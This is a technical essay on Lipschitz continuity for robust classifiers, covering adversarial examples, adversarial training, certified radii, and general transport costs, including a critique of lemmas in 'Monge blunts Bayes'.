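# Lipschitz continuity with respect to norms and general costs as a target for robust classifiers

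## Small input changes, classifier scores and transport costs

Lipschitz continuity limits how fast a function can change. Many classifiers, programs that sort inputs such as photographs into classes, change their answer when somebody alters the input by an amount too small to see. If a classifier's internal score is Lipschitz continuous, the score cannot change faster than a fixed rate as the input changes, so researchers have proposed training classifiers under this limit to protect them against deliberate interference. Most of these researchers measure the change in the input by a norm, a standard measure of size. *Monge blunts Bayes* (Cranko, Menon and colleagues, 2019) used a wider definition, in which any function that assigns a cost to turning one input into another can replace the norm.

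### Scores, labels and margins

A neural network classifier computes a score for every class and picks the class with the highest score. Suppose the scores for a photograph are 4.1 for dog, 3.8 for wolf and 0.5 for cat. The network labels the photograph "dog", and the margin, which is the highest score minus the second highest, is 0.3. With only two classes, a single score is enough. Its sign determines the class, and its absolute value is the margin. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the margin is zero.

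An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen so that the input crosses the classifier's decision boundary although a person would still give it the old label. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, called these altered inputs "adversarial examples". They took a correctly classified image, chose a wrong label, and used an optimisation routine to search for the smallest change that would produce that label while keeping every pixel within its valid range. The routine is approximate, but it succeeded on every image they tried, in every network they studied. They made AlexNet, an image network, classify a series of unrelated photographs as ostriches with an average distortion of about 0.0065.

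Random noise of the same size lowers accuracy far less. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, adversarial perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced a small network's accuracy to zero. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hard for people to read, but the network still classified 51% of them correctly. Szegedy and colleagues also trained two networks of the same design on separate halves of the digits. Perturbations computed for one network and scaled up to a standard deviation of 0.1 caused 43% errors in the other, compared with 2.7% for noise of that size.

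### Norms and adversarial training

A norm measures the size of a change to an input. It assigns the difference v between two inputs a non-negative number ‖v‖, which is zero only when v is zero and doubles when v doubles. The norm of a sum is never greater than the sum of the norms. The two most common norms in the literature are the Euclidean norm, ℓ2, which is the square root of the sum of the squared coordinates of v, and ℓ∞, which is the largest absolute change in any single coordinate.

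The choice of norm determines which input changes count as small. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels. Changing all of them by 0.1 is a change of 0.1 in ℓ∞ but 2.8 in ℓ2, whereas turning one black pixel white is a change of 1 in both. A budget of 0.2 in ℓ∞ therefore allows only the first change, and a budget of 2 in ℓ2 allows only the second.

The most direct defence is to train on perturbed inputs. Szegedy and colleagues had already tried a version of this, mixing a constantly renewed pool of adversarial examples into the training digits, and saw the error on ordinary test digits fall below 1.2%, against 1.6% with a conventional penalty on large weights. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the idea its standard form. Write θ for the network's adjustable weights, x for an input, t for its correct label, L for the loss (a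 number that grows as the answer gets worse) and ε for the adversary's budget. Adversarial training then looks for

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, t) ],

where E is the average over inputs and labels. In words: for each input find the worst loss within a norm ball of radius ε, average these worst losses, and choose the weights that make the average small.

The inner maximum is hard to compute because the loss of a neural network is not concave in δ. It has many separate peaks, and gradient ascent may stop at a low one. In practice, the training program takes a number of steps along the gradient, moves back into the ball whenever a step leaves it, and uses the point it reaches. Mądry and colleagues found encouraging evidence about this method. They restarted the ascent from 100,000 random points around each of several test images, and the peaks it reached all had similar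 heights, with no extreme outliers. They also acknowledged that there might be isolated higher peaks that no gradient method would find. Training therefore minimises a lower bound on the true worst-case loss, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking*, and the worst-case loss can still be high when this bound is low.

### The Lipschitz condition

A limit on the score itself avoids the search. A score h is K-Lipschitz with respect to a norm if

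|h(x) − h(y)| ≤ K‖x − y‖ for all inputs x and y,

and the smallest K that works is its Lipschitz constant. In one dimension this is a cap on steepness. Take h(x) = 2x − 6, with a positive score meaning class A and a negative one class B. Its constant is 2. At x = 5 the score is 4, and since the score can fall by at most 2 for each unit of movement, no change smaller than 2 can bring it to zero. By contrast h(x) = x² has no Lipschitz constant on the whole line, because its slope grows without end, though on the interval from −1 to 1 it has the constant 2. For differentiable scores this holds generally: Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, give the Euclidean constant on a convex region as the largest length the gradient attains there.

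Replacing 2x − 6 by 20x − 60 leaves every input's label and distance from the boundary unchanged, but multiplies the Lipschitz constant and every margin by ten. Neither the constant nor the margin therefore means much without the other. Brau and colleagues give an example using a single small photograph. An ordinary image network, ResNet-56, classified it with a margin of 10.2, but that margin fell to zero within a Euclidean distance of about 0.07. For a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1, the margin and the constant together proved that no change smaller than about 0.24 could alter the photograph's label. This distance is called a certified radius.

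The Lipschitz condition can apply only to a classifier's scores, not its labels. If the two classes in the example are coded as +1 and −1, the label jumps by 2 between x = 2.999 and x = 3.001, a distance of 0.002. That is a rate of 1,000, and closer pairs give higher rates without limit. Any classifier that uses more than one label has such a jump at its decision boundary, however slowly its score changes. "Lipschitz classifier" therefore means a classifier whose score is Lipschitz.

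### Why the bounds of the layers multiply

Szegedy and colleagues traced the fragility they had found to the structure of deep networks, which are chains of layers. A typical layer multiplies its input by a matrix W of learned weights, adds a constant vector b, and replaces negative results with zero. When two inputs differ by a vector r, b cancels out of the difference between their outputs, and W stretches r by at most its largest singular value, the greatest factor by which W can lengthen any vector. Replacing negative numbers with zero never moves two numbers further apart, so the largest singular value of W is an upper bound on the layer's Lipschitz constant.

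Let L₁, L₂ and so on be the Lipschitz bounds of the successive layers. If two inputs differ by r, the first layer's outputs differ by at most L₁‖r‖ in norm. The second layer takes those outputs as its inputs, so its own outputs differ by at most L₂L₁‖r‖. The same argument applies to each later layer, so the bound for the whole network is the product of its layers' bounds.

For AlexNet the bounds were 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11 in the five convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image, and 3.12, 4 and 4 in the three fully connected layers. Each bound is modest, but their product is about 793,000. Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017) observed in *Parseval Networks* that the product can grow exponentially with the number of layers. For example, fifty layers that each at most double a difference give a bound of about 10¹⁵.

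This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a product of worst cases assumes that each layer outputs exactly the difference that the next layer stretches most, which need not happen. For example, if one layer multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse, the product bound is 100, but the two layers together leave every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. Szegedy and colleagues wrote that large bounds do not show that adversarial examples exist, while small bounds guarantee that there are none. The second statement needs a qualification, because a bound is only small in relation to the margin. Dividing all of a network's scores by a million would also divide its bound by a million, but would not make the network more robust. They also conceded that the bounds did not explain why the same perturbations fool different networks.

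Still, the calculation suggested penalising each layer's Lipschitz bound during training, because a large product of these bounds leaves room for adversarial examples. Szegedy and colleagues proposed this in one sentence at the end of their analysis, hoping to lower error on new data, but they gave no algorithm or experiment. Cisse and colleagues later supplied both, with networks whose layers have Lipschitz constants close to 1.

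### Certified and attacked accuracy

Adversarial training remains the most widely used defence, according to *Does Order Matter* (2026), while work on Lipschitz constants aims at guarantees. The two approaches tend to report different numbers, so comparing them directly is misleading.

Suppose a network correctly labels 90 of 100 unperturbed test images. For 25 of those 90, an attack program finds a perturbation within a fixed budget that makes the network mislabel the image, so the attacked accuracy is 65%. For another 50, a proof method uses the margins and the Lipschitz constant to show that no perturbation within the budget can change the label, so the certified accuracy is 50%. The remaining 15 images are unresolved, since a stronger attack might change their labels or a sharper proof might certify them.

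The true robust accuracy lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack. *LiST* (2026) states this ordering in general form and explains that bounds are used because computing the exact distance to the nearest misclassified input is NP-hard (no efficient general method is known). Mądry and colleagues reported 46% accuracy against their strongest gradient attack on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. That figure was an upper bound, which later attacks could only lower. Certified accuracy is a lower bound, provided the proof and the program that carries it out are correct. Because a certificate guarantees only that a prediction is stable, and a stable prediction can be wrong, certified accuracy counts only images the network also classifies correctly.

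The gap between the attacked and certified figures depends on the budget. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) describes a test on networks with controlled Lipschitz constants that labeled every pixel of a pet photograph. Each image was subjected to three attacks, and only the most damaging result counted. The gap widened as the budget grew, partly because the Lipschitz bounds were tight only for small budgets, and perhaps also because the attacks missed the worst perturbations. A wide gap alone is not enough to tell whether the bounds are loose or the attacks are weak.

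### Couplings and transport cost

An adversary may change one input at a time or shift a whole population of inputs, for instance by moving two classes so close together that a classifier can hardly separate them. Cranko and colleagues measured how close two populations are using optimal transport, the theory of how to move mass from one arrangement to another at the lowest total cost.

A coupling is a complete plan for such a move. Let P and N be the distributions of inputs in two classes. A coupling π lists how much of the mass at each point x of P goes to each point y of N, in such a way that everything leaves P and N receives exactly what it should hold. Formally it is a joint distribution with P and N as its marginals. Given a cost c(x, y) for moving one unit of mass from x to y, the transport cost is

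min over couplings π of ∫ c(x, y) dπ(x, y),

the average cost under the cheapest plan.

Two points on each side are enough to see it work. Let P have half its mass at 0 and half at 2, let N have half at 1 and half at 3, and let the cost be the distance |x − y|. Send an amount m from 0 to 1. The rest of the mass at 0, which is ½ − m, must then go to 3. Point 1 still lacks ½ − m, which has to come from 2, and the remaining m at 2 goes to 3. The total is

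m·1 + (½ − m)·3 + (½ − m)·1 + m·1 = 2 − 2m.

The amount m can be anything from 0 to ½. The transport cost is lowest at m = ½, where everything moves one step to the right and the cost is 1. The crossed plan, with m = 0, has a transport cost of 2.

A coupling may split the mass at a single point between several destinations. Gaspard Monge's original 1781 problem did not allow this and can therefore lack a solution, as *Adversarial Computation of Optimal Transport Maps* (2019) explains, whereas a coupling always exists. When the cost is a distance, as it is here, the transport cost is the 1-Wasserstein distance between the two distributions, but the formula does not require a distance. If the cost of moving from 0 to 1 rises to 5 while the points and the other costs stay the same, the total becomes 2 + 2m, and the crossed plan now has the lowest cost, 2.

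## How the norm definition and the general-cost definition differ

The formula for transport cost accepts any price c(x, y) for turning x into y, and Cranko and colleagues gave the Lipschitz condition the same freedom. Their Definition 8 starts from a cost function c, a number K > 0, a set H of scores, and two functions u and v from real numbers to real numbers. The set H is (u, v, K)-Lipschitz with respect to c if

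u(h(x)) − v(h(y)) ≤ K·c(x, y) for every h in H and all inputs x and y.

When u and v are identity functions, the condition becomes h(x) − h(y) ≤ K·c(x, y), and a score h that satisfies it is K-Lipschitz with respect to c. The functions u and v are included for a theorem about strong adversaries, in which one class may be more frequent than the other.

The general-cost definition requires h(x) − h(y) ≤ K·c(x, y) for all x and y, with no absolute value on the left. When an adversary changes x into y at cost c(x, y), the score falls by h(x) − h(y), so the condition limits how far the score can fall for a given cost. If the cost is the same in both directions, swapping x and y gives the same limit on increases, and the two limits together give |h(x) − h(y)| ≤ K·c(x, y). With c(x, y) = ‖x − y‖, this is the usual norm definition.

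### From norms to distances to arbitrary costs

Ordinary Lipschitz continuity requires c to be a distance, as Cranko and colleagues point out. Work on adversarial training usually narrows this further to a distance given by a norm. A distance is never negative, is zero exactly when x = y, is the same in both directions, and obeys the triangle inequality, which means the distance from x to z is at most the distance from x to y plus the distance from y to z. The distance ‖x − y‖ given by a norm also stays the same when both inputs are shifted by the same amount.

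A distance that does not come from a norm can assign different values to the same difference between inputs, depending on where the inputs lie. For payments in euros, the distance |ln x − ln y| between 1 and 2 is about 0.69, the same as between 1,000 and 2,000. The score h(x) = ln x has Lipschitz constant 1 for this distance. It has no Lipschitz constant for |x − y| on the positive numbers, because its slope 1/x grows without limit near zero. Distances also exist for inputs that cannot be subtracted, such as words, where edit distance counts the letters to insert, delete or replace.

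A score can be Lipschitz with respect to a distance and still be discontinuous. One example is the distance that equals 1 between any two different inputs, however close they are. Its transport cost is the total variation distance, which *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) uses to measure how well any test can tell two distributions apart. A score is K-Lipschitz for this distance whenever no two of its values differ by more than K, so it can jump by as much as K between nearby inputs.

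A general cost need not obey any of the rules for distances. Suppose a spam filter's designer assigns zero cost to switching letters between upper and lower case. Then h(x) − h(y) ≤ 0 and h(y) − h(x) ≤ 0 for any two messages that differ only in capitalization, so the filter must give both the same score, making it invariant to capitalization. If the change has zero cost in only one direction, the score cannot fall in that direction but may rise.

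If the cost of moving between two points is infinite, the Lipschitz condition does not limit how much the function can change between them, because the bound K·∞ is infinite. Cranko, Shi and colleagues (2020) use infinite costs for labelled examples in *Generalised Lipschitz Regularisation Equals Distributional Robustness*. The cost of moving between two examples with the same label is the cost of changing the input, and the cost of moving to an example with a different label is infinite. The adversary can then alter a photograph labelled "dog" but cannot change its label to "wolf". Kim and Kwon (2026) use the same cost in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* and note that it prevents the adversary from changing how common each class is.

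Definition 8 also allows negative costs. If c(x, y) = −1, the score at y must exceed the score at x by at least K. If c(x, y) + c(y, x) is negative, no score satisfies the condition.

### A cost with a direction

Suppose an online shop computes a fraud score from the age of an account and blocks accounts with a positive score. A fraudster can let an account grow older, at a cost of 1 per year, but cannot make it younger. For ages x and y in years,

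c(x, y) = y − x if y ≥ x, and c(x, y) = ∞ if y < x.

When y is the greater age, the condition is h(x) − h(y) ≤ K(y − x), so the score can fall by at most K per year. When y is the smaller age, the right-hand side is infinite and the condition always holds, so the score can rise with age at any rate. With K = 0.5, a fraudster whose new account has a score of 3 must wait at least six years before the shop stops blocking it.

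Using |x − y| as the cost would also limit rises in the score. The shop might know that fraudsters tend to buy accounts that have just turned one year old, and might want the score to jump from −1 to 5 on an account's first birthday. The directed cost allows this jump whatever the value of K, but the norm does not allow it for any K. A limit on rises would protect the shop only from people trying to get themselves blocked. However, the directed cost gives an honest customer with a score of −0.1 no guarantee against being blocked tomorrow.

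The order of the arguments matters when costs are directed, and papers use different conventions. *Weak KAM Pairs and Monge-Kantorovich Duality* (Bernard and Buffoni, 2005), a work on mechanics and optimal transport, calls a function φ "c-Lipschitz" if φ(y) − φ(x) ≤ c(x, y). This limits how much φ can rise from x to y, instead of how much it can fall. In the account-age example, it would let the fraud score drop by any amount, which the shop wants to prevent. Replacing φ with −φ converts one convention into the other.

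### The least constant

A smallest K should exist for general costs as it does for norms, but the formula for it is easy to get wrong. The 2020 preprint by Cranko, Shi and colleagues defines the least c-Lipschitz constant of a function f as

inf of (f(x) − f(y)) / c(x, y) over all x and y with c(x, y) ≠ 0.

For f(x) = 2x and c(x, y) = |x − y|, the quotient (f(x) − f(y))/c(x, y) is 2 when x > y and −2 when x < y. Its infimum is −2, but the Lipschitz constant is 2, so the infimum in the definition must be a mistake for the supremum.

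Even with a supremum, the formula leaves out pairs with zero cost. Suppose there are three inputs A, B and C, with cost 0 between A and B and cost 1 between any other two. Let f be 1 at A and 0 at B and C. The largest quotient is 1, from the pair A and C. But f differs by 1 between A and B, where the cost is 0, so no K satisfies the condition.

The conference version by Cranko, Shi and colleagues (2021), which has the same title, corrects both faults. It defines the constant as the smallest λ ≥ 0 for which |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ λ·c(x, y) holds for all x and y. The constant is 2 in the first example and infinite in the second, where no λ satisfies the inequality.

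However, the absolute value in the repaired formula removes the direction from the cost. Suppose a fraud score rises steadily by 10 during an account's first year and then falls by 0.5 each year after that. Under Definition 8, its constant is 0.5, the rate of the steepest fall. The published formula gives 10 because it also counts the rise. For directed costs, the constant that matches Definition 8 is the smallest λ ≥ 0 with f(x) − f(y) ≤ λ·c(x, y) for all pairs (x, y).

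### Why only the cheapest chain counts

The account-age cost still obeys the triangle inequality. If a cost violates it, some detours have a lower total cost than the direct move. Suppose the cost is 1 from A to B, 1 from B to C, and 5 from A directly to C. The score can fall by at most K on each of the two short moves, so it can fall by at most 2K from A to C, even though the direct cost alone would allow a fall of 5K.

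The same reasoning works for every cost. The chain cost c*(x, y) is the infimum of

c(z₀, z₁) + c(z₁, z₂) + … + c(zₙ₋₁, zₙ)

over all finite chains of inputs that start at z₀ = x and end at zₙ = y. A score is K-Lipschitz with respect to c exactly when it is K-Lipschitz with respect to c*.

One half of the proof is immediate. The direct move from x to y is itself a chain, so c*(x, y) ≤ c(x, y), and a score that satisfies h(x) − h(y) ≤ K·c*(x, y) also satisfies the condition for c. For the other half, let h be K-Lipschitz with respect to c and take any chain from x to y. Then

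h(x) − h(y) = [h(z₀) − h(z₁)] + [h(z₁) − h(z₂)] + … + [h(zₙ₋₁) − h(zₙ)],

because every intermediate score appears once with a plus and once with a minus. Each bracket is at most K times the cost of its step, so h(x) − h(y) is at most K times the cost of the whole chain. This is true of every chain, and therefore of the infimum. Bernard and Buffoni use the same step, by induction on the number of moves, to extend a bound on single moves to the cheapest route with n moves.

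The chain cost always obeys the triangle inequality, since joining a chain from x to y with one from y to z gives a chain from x to z. So in the plain case, every condition defined by a cost that violates the triangle inequality is identical to one defined by a cost that satisfies it. Non-negative general costs add new conditions only by allowing costs that are asymmetric, zero between distinct points, or infinite.

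### Squared distances and balls leave only constant scores

The squared distance c(x, y) = (x − y)² is smaller than the norm |x − y| for changes below 1 and larger for changes above 1. Splitting a change into equal steps lowers the total squared distance but leaves the total norm unchanged. Going from 0 to 1 has cost 1 in a single step, ¼ + ¼ = ½ in two equal steps, and n·(1/n)² = 1/n in n equal steps. This total approaches zero as n grows, so the chain cost from 0 to 1 is zero. The chain cost from 1 to 0 is also zero, so any h that is Lipschitz with respect to c must satisfy h(0) = h(1).

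The same argument applies to inputs other than 0 and 1. If a path of length D joins two inputs, cutting it into n equal pieces gives a chain whose total cost is at most D²/n, which shrinks to zero as n grows. So if a path of finite length joins any two inputs in the domain, only constant scores are K-Lipschitz for the squared distance, however large K is. The set of all images with pixel values between 0 and 1 is such a domain, because the straight line between two images stays within the set. Any score on it that is K-Lipschitz for the squared distance therefore gives every image the same label.

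If the score can change by at most K(x − y)² between x and y, then its average slope between them is at most K|x − y| in absolute value. This bound goes to zero as y approaches x, so its derivative is zero everywhere and the score is constant.

Any power p of the distance above 1 has this effect, since n steps of length D/n cost n·(D/n)^p = D^p/n^(p−1), which tends to 0 as n grows. This limits the generality of the main theorem in Cranko, Shi and colleagues (2021), which concerns worst-case averages. The theorem covers costs that scale by aᵏ when the change in the input scales by a, for any k ≥ 1, but it also requires the function to have a finite least Lipschitz constant with respect to the cost. If k > 1 and the costs are finite, only constant functions have one, and for them the theorem is trivial. Squared costs are still useful in distributional robustness to penalize an adversary for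 moving a whole population of inputs, provided the score need not be Lipschitz with respect to them.

The norm ball of adversarial training fares no better. Written as a cost, it is

c(x, y) = 0 if ‖x − y‖ ≤ ε, and c(x, y) = ∞ otherwise,

which Kim and Kwon call the most popular choice of cost in their setting. With ε = 0.1, ten free steps lead from 0 to 1. On a connected domain a chain of free steps joins any two inputs, so once again only constant scores qualify.

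The Lipschitz condition for the ball cost rules out any decision boundary because it applies to all pairs of inputs. A useful robust classifier keeps its label constant within ε of typical photographs and has its decision boundary in regions where photographs are rare. The condition applies in those regions too, and it requires equal scores on the two sides of any boundary.

Kim and Kwon also find the ball cost "too singular", but for a statistical reason. In their example, three classes each consist of a single point, and the adversary can only just bring all three points together, so even the best classifier is wrong two times out of three. If one of the points moves outwards even slightly, the adversary can no longer reach it, and the best achievable error drops to one third. They replace the ball cost with (d(x, y)/ε)^p, where d is a distance and p is greater than 1. This cost behaves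 more smoothly and approaches the ball cost as p grows, except at a distance of exactly ε. It solves their statistical problem but would not help here, because a power above 1 also leaves only constant scores.

### Square roots and gaps between inputs

Square-root costs reverse the arithmetic. With c(x, y) = √|x − y|, going from 0 to 1 directly costs 1, and going in n equal steps costs n·√(1/n) = √n. Detours only add to the price, the triangle inequality holds, and the chain cost equals the cost itself. Scores that are K-Lipschitz for this cost are Hölder continuous with exponent ½. In general, Hölder continuity with exponent α means

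|h(x) − h(y)| ≤ K|x − y|^α.

For exponents above 1 only constants remain, so the norm, with exponent 1, is the last power that leaves any choice.

With K = 1, the square-root cost gives a looser bound than the norm for changes smaller than 1 and a stricter bound for larger ones. The score √x satisfies the square-root bound even though its slope is infinite at zero. If a two-class score is 0.3, no change smaller than 0.3 can bring it to zero under the norm, but under the square-root cost a change of 0.09 may be enough, since √0.09 = 0.3. A score of 3 is safe for changes up to 3 under the norm and up to 9 under the square-root cost. Adversarial perturbations are small, so the square-root cost usually gives the weaker guarantee.

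*A quantitative theory for the continuity equation* (2016) applies optimal transport with concave costs of this kind to a problem about flows. It explains that, for such a cost, a single function that is Lipschitz with respect to it is enough to calculate the transport cost, whereas squared distances require more than one function.

Gaps between the permitted inputs can also keep the cost of a chain from falling to zero. A pixel in a typical digital image has 256 levels. If black is 0 and white is 1, the smallest possible step is 1/255, and going from black to white in 255 such steps costs 255·(1/255)² = 1/255 under the squared distance. For whole images, the lowest-cost chain changes one pixel by one level at a time, and its cost is the sum of the absolute pixel changes divided by 255. The squared Euclidean distance on digital images therefore gives an ordinary Lipschitz condition in the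 ℓ1 norm, with a constant 255 times smaller. As the levels become finer, the condition tightens and comes closer to forcing the function to be constant.

Wider gaps between permitted inputs let the score vary more. If the permitted inputs are the numbers from 0 to 1 and from 2 to 3, a score that is K-Lipschitz for the squared distance must be constant on each interval, but the two constants may differ by up to K because crossing the gap costs at least 1. Under the ball cost with ε = 0.5, the two constants may differ by any amount. If each class occupies one interval, a score with two different constants separates the classes perfectly.

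This works only if the adversary cannot submit 1.5. A pixel-by-pixel mixture of a dog photograph and a wolf photograph may not resemble anything real, but it is a valid image, and the network will give it a score. The domain has to include everything an adversary can submit, not just the inputs that occur naturally. Restricting pixels to 256 levels does not fix the ball cost either, because free steps connect all images whenever the ℓ∞ budget is at least one level.

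### Two functions instead of one

The proof that only chains count relies on each intermediate score cancelling out. With two different functions u and v it does not cancel. Adding the condition for a move from x to z to the condition for a move from z to y gives

u(h(x)) − v(h(y)) ≤ K·[c(x, z) + c(z, y)] + [v(h(z)) − u(h(z))].

The last bracket is an added cost for stopping at z. If v is larger than u there, a long chain of low-cost steps includes many of these added costs, so its total cost is no longer low.

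For example, suppose the cost is the squared distance, with K = 1, h(x) = x, v(t) = t and u(t) = t − ¼. The condition is then x − y − ¼ ≤ (x − y)², which always holds because it is equivalent to (x − y − ½)² ≥ 0. A non-constant score can therefore satisfy the definition. Going from 1 to 0 in n equal steps gives a total cost of 1/n, plus ¼ for each step after the first. This total is 1 for one step, 0.75 for two and about 0.83 for three, and it keeps growing as n increases.

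Optimal transport needs this freedom. According to *Duality Theorems and Vector Measures in Optimal Transportation Theory* (2025), the transport cost between P and N for the squared distance equals the largest possible value of

∫ ψ dP + ∫ φ dN

over pairs of functions with ψ(x) + φ(y) ≤ |x − y|², provided both distributions have finite second moments (their average squared distance from zero is finite). Let P have all its mass at 0 and N all its mass at 1, so that the transport cost is 1. With a single function, ψ = h and φ = −h, only constants satisfy the inequality, and the formula gives 0. The pair ψ(x) = x² − 2x and φ(y) = y² satisfies the inequality for all x and y between 0 and 1, and gives the correct value.

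Bhagoji and colleagues obtain such a pair from a classifier. Their cost c(x, y) is 0 if the adversary can turn x and y into the same input, and 1 otherwise. It is not a distance, because it is zero between many different inputs, and with a single function it would cause the same collapse as the ball cost. Let g(y) be 1 if the classifier labels everything within the adversary's reach of y as negative, and 0 otherwise. Let f(x) be 0 if it labels everything within reach of x as positive, and 1 otherwise. Then g(y) − f(x) ≤ c(x, y) for all inputs. The difference g(y) − f(x) is 1 only if everything within reach of y is labeled negative and everything within reach of x is labeled positive. The adversary then cannot turn x and y into the same input, because that input would need both labels, so the cost is also 1. Near the decision boundary, f is 1 and g is 0, and this difference is the extra term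 that stops the chains.

Every classifier gives such a pair, however steep its score, so a two-function condition can be much weaker than a plain Lipschitz condition. In the extreme case u = v = 0, every score satisfies Definition 8 for every non-negative cost. Whether a (u, v, K)-Lipschitz condition provides any protection depends on the choice of u and v.

Lemma 14 of *Monge blunts Bayes* lists three restrictions on the choice of u and v. It states that u(h(x)) − v(h(x)) is 2K-Lipschitz if c is symmetric, that u − v is bounded if c obeys the triangle inequality, and that u ≤ v if c is zero exactly when x = y. Only the last statement is correct. Setting y = x in the definition gives u(h(x)) − v(h(x)) ≤ K·c(x, x) = 0, so u cannot exceed v at any value that a score in H takes.

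A single example refutes the other two claims. Let h(x) = x, c(x, y) = |x − y|, u(t) = −100t² and v(t) = 0. The condition holds for every K because its left-hand side is never positive, and c is a metric. But u − v = −100t² is neither bounded nor Lipschitz on the real line. The proof for symmetric costs has a minus sign where the sum of two inequalities should have a plus. The proof for costs that satisfy the triangle inequality replaces the upper bound c(x, y) + c(y, z) with the smaller quantity c(x, z), which the triangle inequality does not justify.

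Bernard and Buffoni show when two functions reduce to one. For a continuous cost c on a compact connected space, they consider tight pairs, in which neither function can be improved while the other stays fixed. If c obeys the triangle inequality and c(x, x) = 0 for every x, the two functions in a tight pair are equal, even if c is not symmetric. They can therefore differ only when c violates the triangle inequality or c(x, x) is nonzero for some x.

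The general version of the hardness theorem in *Monge blunts Bayes* generally requires c(x, x), the cost of leaving an input unchanged, to be positive. Let π be the share of positive inputs. With the logistic loss, the theorem uses u(t) = πt and v(t) = (1 − π)t, which coincide when the classes are equally frequent. When π is 0.9, setting y = x gives 0.8·h(x) ≤ K·c(x, x). If c were a distance, c(x, x) would be zero and no score could be positive, although 90% of the inputs belong to the positive class. A score of 2 requires K·c(x, x) to be at least 1.6. As Cranko and colleagues remark, c therefore cannot in general be a distance unless π = ½. Their proof uses only u ≤ v, so the errors elsewhere in Lemma 14 do not affect it. They regard the restriction as a possible difficulty for the adversary, who can change the inputs but not the proportions of the classes.

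## Proofs that the constraint protects inputs and averages

The protection that a Lipschitz score gives to a single input carries over from norms to general costs almost unchanged. Let h be K-Lipschitz with respect to c, and let h(x) = m be positive, so that x has the positive label. For every x', the definition gives

h(x') ≥ h(x) − K·c(x, x') = m − K·c(x, x').

If c(x, x') is less than m/K, the right-hand side is positive and x' has the same label as x. The certified radius of x is therefore m/K, in the units of the cost. For example, a spam filter's designer might set the cost at 1 for each replaced word and 0 for changes in capitalization. With K = 1.5, a message with a spam score of 4 has a certified radius of about 2.67. A spammer can replace two words and change any capitalization at a total cost of 2, and the filter will still block the message. A third replaced word raises the cost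 to 3, which exceeds the certified radius, so the guarantee no longer applies.

This proof applies the Lipschitz condition once, to the pair x and x', so the cost need not obey the triangle inequality. If it does not, the guarantee covers more inputs than those whose direct cost from x is within the radius, because h is also K-Lipschitz for the chain cost. For example, let the cost be 1 from A to B, 1 from B to C and 5 from A to C, with K = 1 and a score of 3 at A. The direct cost from A to C exceeds the radius of 3, but the chain through B has a total cost of 2, so C must have the same label as A.

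For an input with a negative score, h(x) = −m, the adversary has to raise the score. The Lipschitz condition bounds this increase by the cost of the reverse move, from x' to x: h(x') − h(x) ≤ K·c(x', x). So x' keeps the negative label if c(x', x) is less than m/K, but the adversary moves from x to x' and never incurs that cost. For an honest customer of the online shop, the guarantee therefore covers only changes that make the account younger, which cannot happen.

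To protect both labels, a designer can impose the condition in both directions. The score is then K-Lipschitz with respect to the smaller of c(x, y) and c(y, x), which is a symmetric cost. For account ages this cost is the norm |x − y|, so the score can no longer jump when an account turns one year old. A directed cost therefore helps only if one of the two labels does not need protection.

### The radius with several classes

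With more than two classes, a change to the input can lower the winning score and raise the runner-up at the same time. Let F(x) be the list of all scores, and let L be its Lipschitz constant when the Euclidean norm measures changes in both the input and the list. A change δ to the input moves the list by at most L‖δ‖₂. The fastest way to close the gap between the top two scores is to lower one and raise the other by the same amount. If the list moves a distance s in this way, each of the two scores changes by s/√2 and the gap shrinks by √2·s. The label therefore cannot change while √2·L‖δ‖₂ is less than the margin, which gives

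certified radius = margin / (√2·L).

Brau and colleagues state the result for all ℓp norms, with 2^(1/q) in place of √2, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. For ℓ∞ the factor is 2, because each of the two scores can change by as much as L‖δ‖∞.

A common test radius for CIFAR-10 is 36/255, or about 0.141. At L = 1, certifying this radius requires a margin of √2 · 0.141, or about 0.20. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and a perturbation of this size spread evenly over them changes each by about two thirds of one brightness level.

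Multiplying all the scores by ten would leave the radius at 0.141, so training has to enlarge the margins while holding the constant down. Brau and colleagues point out that nearly every feed-forward network made of standard layers is Lipschitz with some constant (attention layers are the exception). A useful certificate also requires a known constant and margins that are large compared with it.

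General costs work the same way if the condition applies to differences between scores. If Fᵢ − Fⱼ is K-Lipschitz with respect to c for every ordered pair of classes i and j, the certified radius is margin/K. The pairs include both Fᵢ − Fⱼ and Fⱼ − Fᵢ, so the condition limits changes in both directions. A directed cost again helps only if some classes are left unprotected.

These certificates are attractive because they need little computation. Once L is known, one ordinary evaluation of the network and one division give the radius. The alternatives need more. Complete verification either proves that no perturbation of a given size changes the label or finds one that does. This problem is NP-complete for networks with ReLU activations, which replace negative values with zero. Randomized smoothing adds random noise to many copies of the input and takes a majority vote, so it needs many evaluations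 of the network, and its guarantee holds only with a stated probability.

### Why a large constant does not prove fragility

A small constant and a large margin together prove that an input is robust, but a large constant does not prove that it isn't. The constant is the steepest slope anywhere, which may be in a place that doesn't affect the input's robustness. Suppose h(x) = x up to x = 5, and h rises at a rate of 1,000 after that. The constant is 1,000, so the input x = 5, with a score of 5, gets a certified radius of only 0.005. Its real distance from the decision boundary is 5, because the boundary is at x = 0. The steep part begins on the other side of the input, where it only makes the score more positive.

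Scores can also rise and fall together. If F₁(x) = 1000x + 1 and F₂(x) = 1000x, class 1 scores 1 higher at every input, so no perturbation can change the label. But the list of scores has a Lipschitz constant of about 1,414, so the formula certifies a radius of only 0.0005. The difference F₁ − F₂ has a Lipschitz constant of zero, and bounding it instead would prove that the label never changes. An older certificate by Hein and Andriushchenko uses the slope of such differences for this reason.

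For deep networks, the usual estimate of L adds more exaggeration because it multiplies the worst cases of all the layers. Szegedy and colleagues calculated a product of 793,000 for AlexNet. At that value, a certified radius of 36/255 would require a margin of about 158,000.

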